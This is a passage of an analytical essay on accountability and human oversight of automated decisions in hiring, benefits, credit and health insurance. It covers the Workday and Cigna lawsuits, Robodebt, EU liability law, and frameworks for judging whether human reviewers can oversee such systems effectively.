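An American court now has to decide whether applicants rejected by different employers can challenge the one system those employers used. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he says some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intention.

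In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had objected that these people had different qualifications and that employers used its recommendations differently. Lin reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that if the system disadvantages older applicants, it does so for all of them, so "their claims rise and fall together". This reasoning is close to the idea of correlated error. But the order was preliminary, and Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard, roughly whether his allegations were plausible.

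More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on claims of age, sex, race and disability discrimination, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They contend that Workday's tools apply shared screening logic across employers, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

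Workday replies that there is no single system. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the class and asked Lin to break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the filings, Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the court accepts that evidence, it will be harder to blame the software for the rejections.

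Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The dispute also matters for oversight. If every employer does run a different configuration, fewer applicants share the same error, but an auditor would have to check hundreds of systems, and correcting one would not correct the others.

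### Officials who disagree with one another

Critics of premise 2 point out that independent officials often treat the same case very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. At one insurance company they describe, two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%, far more than its executives expected.

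This variation between judges doesn't help an asylum seeker, because she appears before only one of them. A single consistent standard, if it were no worse than the average judge, would at least stop the outcome from depending on which judge she gets. Job applicants and borrowers, however, can apply elsewhere, so disagreement between employers or lenders gives them another chance.

A rejected job applicant can apply to another employer, but people who claim a state benefit usually have only one agency to apply to, so their closest alternative is an appeal. An appeal offers a real second chance only if the person who hears it does not rely on the same score.

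Consistency is also worth less if the shared system is worse than the people it replaces. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the candidates whom recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal found by hand with those the portal's AI recommender suggested. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for themselves. But the recruiters chose which jobs to consult the AI for, so those jobs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

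### When one correction reaches everyone

Whoever controls a shared system can correct an error for everyone at once, which no one can do with a large staff of officials. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when every outcome depends on a single algorithm. The pymetrics study supports them, because the researchers could run old applicants through the models again and see what would have happened. Officials can't reproduce their past decisions that exactly. An agency that keeps its data could rerun old cases with a corrected formula and find everyone it had wronged.

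England's exam grades were corrected within days because all the pupils saw their results at once and the government had replacement grades ready. Robodebt lasted for years because the tribunal corrected debts only one at a time. Correcting a whole system therefore requires someone who can see many cases together and someone with authority over the system who is willing to use it or whom a court can compel to do so.

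Some errors also go unnoticed. A claimant who receives a false debt notice knows about it, but an employer that screens out a good applicant never learns how well she would have done the job. She may not know that software was involved. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, experts suggest this is one reason there have been so few lawsuits over such tools.

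A company can also check its system and miss the error by pooling results across positions. As a rule of thumb, American regulators consider that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group. Researchers at pymetrics had applied this test to all positions pooled together, and the system passed. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result with pooled data, in which Black applicants passed at about 90% of the rate for White applicants. When they tested each position separately, about 11% of positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions had received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

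## Who answers for an automated decision

Finding an error in a hiring model or a benefit formula does not settle who has to answer for it. Premise 3 is that existing arrangements often leave nobody answerable, though the record is mixed. A Finnish tribunal held a lender to account over a single refusal, but Robodebt ran for years while tribunal members kept rejecting its method.

### What it means to answer

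The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relation between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

An arrangement can have some of these elements without the others. When a Robodebt claimant appealed, the tribunal could demand an explanation and cancel her debt, but the department faced no consequence that made it change the formula. The Ombudsman could question the department about the whole scheme but could not order it to stop.

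Accountability in this sense differs from moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame, and from legal liability, which concerns who must pay. For example, a minister may deserve blame for something that no forum ever examines, and an insurer may pay for an accident it had no part in. An accountability gap exists when nobody can make any person or body explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. The gap can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

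### Unpredictable systems and many hands

Philosophers have mostly discussed gaps in moral responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after its release can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve blame for what it does.

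Suppose a lender's model retrains every night on the latest repayments. One week it starts refusing people who apply after midnight, because a few such borrowers have just defaulted. Nobody intended this rule or knew about it, but the lender chose to let the model change without a test when it could have reviewed each new version before using it. A deployer that knows it can't predict what a system will do has more reason to limit what the system decides.

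Matthias's argument also fits few of the known scandals. Robodebt's formula did not learn, and government lawyers had identified its flaw before the scheme began. AI agents may fit the argument better because they choose many of their own steps, although the deployer still decides which steps an agent may take unsupervised.

A gap in responsibility can also arise when every part of a system is predictable. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to software. For example, one contractor might assemble benefit records, another might train a model on them, an agency's statisticians might choose the cutoff, and a manager might cut the budget for manual checks. A claimant could then lose her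 benefit because the records omit part of her rent, the cutoff is strict and nobody checks her file. Each contributor could truthfully say that she would have kept it if the others had acted differently.

An inquiry with strong enough powers can often establish who was responsible for an automated decision. The Robodebt commission could compel witnesses to give evidence, which no ordinary claimant can do, but it reported eight years after the scheme began.

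### Passing the blame and keeping secrets

Buying a system from another company splits responsibility between provider and deployer, and each can say the other is responsible. SCHUFA pointed to the lenders that used its scores, and Workday points to the employers that configure its software. If an applicant sued one of those employers, the employer might say that the software had done the ranking. The law can make both companies answerable, and the CJEU took a step in that direction when it held that a score can itself be a decision.

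Even when the forum knows who is responsible, secrecy can prevent it from judging what happened. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret, so Loomis could not test how the tool had calculated his score. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in 2016, reasoning partly that he could check the answers on which the score was based and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and doubts over the tool's accuracy. Such a warning may make judges more careful, but it doesn't help defendants dispute their scores.

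Disclosure alone would not always have solved this. Even if a company disclosed all the millions of numerical weights in a learned model, the person affected might still not know why she was refused.

### The person closest to the machine

Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame, or only one of several people who deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

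In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and found that its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

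Office staff can end up in a similar position. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argued that companies expect the people who review automated decisions to take responsibility for those decisions but give the reviewers no power. His main example was content moderation, where software picks the posts that moderators see and strict instructions govern how they label them. The Arkansas nurse who visited Tammy Dobbs had as little power over Dobbs's weekly hours of care. Clyde's opinion piece gives no figures on how often employers blame such staff when something goes wrong.

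A nominal reviewer can also be useful to an organisation before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that stresses a human role to make a system look as good as possible. They object that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention has any effect.

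Wilson and colleagues trace part of the incentive to the law. Some of the GDPR's protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company gains by claiming that a person took part and has little reason to be more specific. The SCHUFA ruling has narrowed that loophole, because a lender that draws strongly on a score can't escape the restriction by having an employee sign the refusal. *Humanwashing* is an argument about language and doesn't measure how many organisations mislead people in this way.

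### Systems that people do not know about

Someone who doesn't know that software decided her case will not ask who is responsible for the software. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees the country's freedom of information law, reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It checked whether a member of the public could find out through fairly simple searches that an agency was automating decisions.

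Only four of 23 agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making, according to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. They included the tax office and Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. Another nine (39%) referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten (43%) did not mention it. None had published guidelines or a policy on the subject, and even the four that disclosed their use did not clearly explain how it worked in practice.

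These figures don't show that most of the agencies were hiding something, because an agency with legal authority to automate decisions may not use it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did. It searched for outside evidence and concluded that at least two others were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but it did not disclose there that software calculated the fees people paid through its online portal. The statement may well have been true, since a fee calculator need not contain any AI, but it reassured readers about AI, which the regulator may not have used, without mentioning the automation it did use.

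The agencies also had an excuse, because the OAIC had never told them in its guidelines to disclose automated decisions. The office believes that the Freedom of Information Act already requires disclosure, and it has drafted new guidance. The Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* comments on that draft. The Act also protects people from harm caused by an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing the rule, but this is of little use to someone who never learns that the rule exists.

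From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law will also have to state in their privacy policies whether software makes, or plays a large part in, decisions with serious effects on people, according to Mondaq. This should make such systems easier to find, but a claimant won't learn from a general policy that a program decided her own case.

### Who pays for the harm

A person who does find out may want compensation. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws to make it easier to get. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, was meant for people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume, under certain conditions, that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission gave the example of someone who had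 suffered discrimination in a recruitment process that used AI.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, but according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

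Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Differences are appearing even without the directive. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree that, since 30 September 2026, has given people harmed by AI systems a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and a direct claim against the defendant's insurer. Someone harmed by the same system in Austria or France can't rely on that decree.

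In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the AI liability rules to return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act imposes duties and fines, and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

The Commission's other proposal did become law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour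 causes, so the unpredictability that worried Matthias is not in itself a defence.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

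A further presumption applies when the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She need not explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), countries have some freedom to remove that defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it.

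This help with proof does not help the people in most of the cases about loans, jobs and benefits, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under it. A patient injured because diagnostic software missed a tumour could bring a claim, but a rejected job applicant could not, nor could the Finnish applicant whose language and gender lowered his score.

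A claim over a false benefit debt would normally fail for the same reason. If the debt caused a recognised depressive illness, the directive would cover that type of harm, but the claimant would have to persuade a court that a wrong calculation made the software unsafe. Similarly, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable under the directive for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses through purchases or payments, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Other laws, including the GDPR and discrimination law, may still provide compensation, but without the directive's presumptions.

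Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many are behind. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no visible progress. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft as of 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An EU directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so until a country passes its own law, claimants there mostly have to rely on the old rules.

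The new rules also cover only products that come onto the market, or into service, from that date. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will run side by side for about ten years. An AI system already in use can come under the new rules if an update or continued learning changes it substantially. Britain is further behind. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that product liability should cover software and AI, and expects to report in late 2027.

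### Responsible in principle

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a special responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, which are flexible enough to deal with unpredictable machines. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asked those who believe in the gap to specify when it arises, and doubted that it would matter much if it did. Strict liability supports his doubt, since it makes a company compensate the victim whether or not anyone deserves blame.

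A simple version of this position is that the deploying organisation is always responsible. It chose to use the system, it benefits from the results, and it can switch the system off. Courts and regulators tend to agree. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Finland's regulator likewise holds banks responsible when they use somebody else's scores.

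If premise 3 means that nobody is legally or morally responsible, these critics are right to reject it, because the deployer nearly always is. But Moffatt knew he had been talking to a chatbot, had saved a screenshot of its answer and could use a small-claims tribunal. Most people harmed by a hidden score have none of these advantages.

Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 100,000 people, and each then pays €500 more for credit elsewhere, a total loss of €50 million. One in five learns that the model was to blame. Of these 20,000 people, one in ten can get the evidence to prove it, and half of those can afford to sue. Even if all 1,000 win, the lender pays €500,000, or 1% of the harm. If correcting the model cost more than that, the lender would lose money by doing so. The number of claims would probably be even smaller, because few people would spend thousands of euros on a lawyer to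 recover €500.

Collective lawsuits can reduce each person's legal costs. According to The Legal 500, every EU country now has a procedure for them under the Representative Actions Directive. But that directive protects consumers in disputes with businesses, so it does not help a benefit claimant sue a government department. Even when people win against a government, taxpayers bear the cost, as they did with the compensation for Robodebt, which the officials who ran the scheme did not have to pay.

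Premise 3 is therefore more convincing as a claim about what affected people can do in practice, although nobody has measured how often they fail. Those who made a deployer answer usually had help from an institution. Deanna Amato and the disabled people in Arkansas had legal aid lawyers, and the Finnish applicant made no progress until the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took up his case.

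## What counts as human oversight

Premise 4 is that human oversight reduces the harm or makes someone answerable for it. Organisations use the word "oversight" for different arrangements, from a doctor who signs refusals in batches to a regulator that can ban a system. We can infer little about the others from evidence that one fails, so testing the premise requires defining "oversight" first.

### Gates and switches

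With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system decides by default while a person watches and can intervene. Under institutional oversight, bodies can approve, audit, change or stop the whole system, but they may never look at an individual case.

People often use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human in the loop" can refer to someone who labels training examples or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They define both terms by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process reaches a decision by default but she can prevent, change or override the result.

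One way to tell whether a human is in the loop or on the loop is to imagine that a benefits official goes on leave without a replacement. If refusals pile up unsent, she was in the loop, but if they go out as usual, she was on the loop at most. An older scale of automation ranks a computer that needs a person's approval to act just one level below a computer that gives her a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, because a decision that nobody responds to is blocked under the first system and takes effect under the second.

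Someone on the loop can intervene at different times. She can watch decisions as they happen and stop one before it takes effect. She can read the logs every week and adjust the system, which helps future applicants but not those it has already refused. Or she can set limits in advance. No driver can correct an emergency brake in the moment, but someone can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise it later. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. Weekly reviews and advance limits act on the system as a whole, so they overlap with institutional oversight, which also includes approval before launch and outside audits.

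### Why clicking "approve" is not oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously, and in a position to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. A person who must click "approve" on every decision is in the loop, because nothing happens without the click. But if she clicks without exercising judgment, she reduces no risk and so is not an overseer by this definition.

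Baum and Laux argue that oversight always belongs on the loop, since an overseer corrects a process from outside. This is partly a matter of definition. A doctor who must sign every denial is in the loop, yet she protects patients if she reads every file and refuses to sign the bad denials. Baum and Laux would reply that she has two roles, one as a step in the process and one as its overseer. They warn that running a process can make a person lose the distance she needs to criticise it, and recommend adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

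Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish setups by what a person's answers can change. A driver might only be able to accept or reject the one route her navigation software proposes, or she might choose from several finished routes, or work out the route with the software step by step. They argue that the step-by-step arrangement has the greatest potential for safety, because each question reveals something about what the system is doing, but they concede that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. A system can also ask many questions whose answers don't affect the result.

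Even someone outside the process may lose her independence over time. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After years of working with it, she may judge danger by the system's criteria, which would make her less likely to notice the patients it misses.

### Four conditions for a person to be effective

A person's position relative to a decision does not show whether she can oversee it effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four conditions.

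- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. She does not need perfect knowledge.
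- **Self-control.** She can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees university admissions could have all the power and knowledge she needs and use them to do harm.

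Intentions can also fail for ordinary reasons. A recruiter who has to find the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software may find that the two duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which adopts the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but says that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

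Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since the answer differs between a factory robot and a loan model. Some measures can also both help and hurt oversight. If an employer makes reviewers explain every override, they may become more careful, or they may let errors pass to avoid the paperwork.

On their account, a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An organisation that denies its reviewers the facts or the authority therefore cannot fairly blame them for what the system does. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this kind of unfair blame.

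### Judging oversight by its results

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, attended by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy.

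"Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained people for the role, so the journalists who kept reporting on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would not count, however much they achieved. The definition also allows several people to share oversight, so no one person has to be able to do all of it. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an individual AI-generated report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order retraining after complaints from patients.

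Sterz and colleagues judge effectiveness by the person overseeing the system, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm became less likely or less severe. An agency can check before launch whether its reviewers have the authority and information they need, but it can measure harm only afterwards. It then needs a comparison to tell whether oversight reduced the harm, since the provider may have improved the model. Even a well-equipped reviewer may not reduce harm if the system makes no errors she could correct. The definitions otherwise fit together well, partly because Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers and *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, so their agreement is not independent support.

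An older idea, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

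Neither condition requires anyone to watch individual decisions. Robodebt failed the tracking condition because its formula did not account for when people had earned their money, which determined their entitlement. It did better on tracing, since officials had legal advice about the flaw. A model that retrains itself every night might do well on tracking because it responds closely to new facts, but fail on tracing because nobody understands how it now works.

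### The insurer's doctors

In 2019 Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp otherwise fully automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor applies the term more widely, to human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. Wagner's narrower sense is more useful, because a judge who reads a risk score and then weighs the whole case is influenced by the score but does not rubber-stamp it.

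A dispute over Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, is about what counts as human oversight. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described the company's claim-review process, PxDx, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software picked out claims that did not match the list, and doctors employed by Cigna signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes a claim.

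One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, whose blood test for vitamin D deficiency cost $350. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

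Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, correctly coded claims. It added that nobody is denied treatment, since the review takes place after treatment. Patients sued in July 2023. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approved a denial.

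In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the patients' case against Cigna to proceed. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News, Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law, but dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits and removed three of the six named plaintiffs.

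The judge was ruling on the patients' allegations, and no court has yet established how long the doctors spent or what they looked at. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek class status. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

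Cigna's doctors were in the loop for denials, which they had to sign, but not for correctly coded claims, which the company's PxDx system could approve automatically. If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors could refuse to sign but had neither the patient's file nor the time to consider the case. ProPublica also reported that Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which could encourage them to put speed ahead of care.

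If Cigna's account is right, its doctors had enough information to check whether the software had applied the coverage policy correctly, but they would not have seen the medical record that persuaded van Terheyden's outside reviewer. A procedure code can reveal a mismatch without showing whether the patient needed the test. Whether a reviewer has enough facts therefore depends on which errors she is supposed to catch.

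### When one condition is missing

Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change the funding tool's results, even when they see an error. But the tool cannot run without the answers they record, so they are in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. A person can therefore be necessary to every decision and unable to correct any of them. Reporting an error would help only if the report reached someone with the authority to act on it.

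Formal authority to override a system may not be enough either, if people can't readily use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

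Experts cannot oversee a system if they have no power to change its decisions. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, set up an external advisory group for its 2020 grading algorithm, but the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the model. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent. An advisory panel cannot correct a grade itself, but it can contribute to accountability if the agency has to answer its objections in public.

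A supervisor who can stop the system but sees only averages can miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims a week and normally refuses 10% of them. A fault then raises the refusal rate from 10% to 40% among 1,000 claimants who have two part-time jobs. That adds 300 wrongful refusals, but the overall rate rises only to 10.3%. If the overall rate usually varies between 9.5% and 10.5%, the supervisor has no reason to look further.

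If she did learn of the fault, stopping the whole system would protect those 300 people each week but delay everyone else's claims. She would do better if she could see refusal rates for each group and pause decisions for just one. She could be quite effective against a different fault, such as one that doubled refusals overnight.

The table applies the four conditions to these cases. The supervisor is invented, so her self-control and intentions are assumptions.

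| Person or body | Power to change the outcome | Relevant facts | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctor, according to ProPublica | On paper | No patient file | Doubtful at 1.2 seconds a claim | Doubtful, given the scorecards |
| Cigna doctor, according to Cigna | Yes | Enough to check codes against policy | Disputed | Disputed |
| Australian aged-care assessor | No | Often | Probably | Probably |
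| Polish employment adviser | On paper, sometimes prohibited | Limited | Weakened by workload | Not known |
| Ofqual's advisory group | No | Not known | Probably | Probably |
| Supervisor who sees only averages | Can stop everything | Only for large faults | Yes | Yes |

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Organisations often assume that their staff meet such conditions. In its 2025 report, the European Data Protection Supervisor lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed.

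Organisations assume that a system will only ever meet the conditions it was built for, and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. But a system that fails to detect that a case is unusual will not refer it for that reason. Even a system that detects high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have programmed it to stop. EDPS gives the example of a benefits system, which it argues should alert an official when it finds a conflict between a claimant's income records and her own declaration.

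Another seven assumptions concern the way people and systems work together:

- Automation does not influence human judgment.
- A process is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The supervisor has the authority to decide.
- People and machines together do better than either alone.
- The tools for overriding the system work.
- Explanations of the system's outputs improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.

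Some of these beliefs are true in some settings. EDPS acknowledges that explanations can help people understand a system, but they mostly describe how it handles routine cases and may give reviewers false confidence about unusual ones. The belief that oversight can make up for a poor system may do harm before the system is in use, because an organisation that expects its staff to catch errors has less reason to test for them. According to EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to notice bad advice, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it.

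The remaining three assumptions are that the people overseeing a system know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. Without clear instructions, a reviewer may not know whether she is allowed to disagree. On intentions, the EDPS cites Robodebt, where performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

EDPS limits its list to real-time oversight, which excludes audits and approval before launch. On ability, it draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge more generally whether its decisions are acceptable. An official judging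 this way may catch a benefit award of zero for someone with no income, but she would probably have to recalculate the claim herself to catch an award that is 10% too low.

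## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use a machine's advice. Fewer have studied professionals who use such advice in courts, recruitment and child protection. The results are evidence about one part of premise 4, the claim that oversight reduces harm, and only for case-by-case review.

### People and machines on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects measured in 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

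The pooled results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). People working with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people working without AI (g = 0.64).

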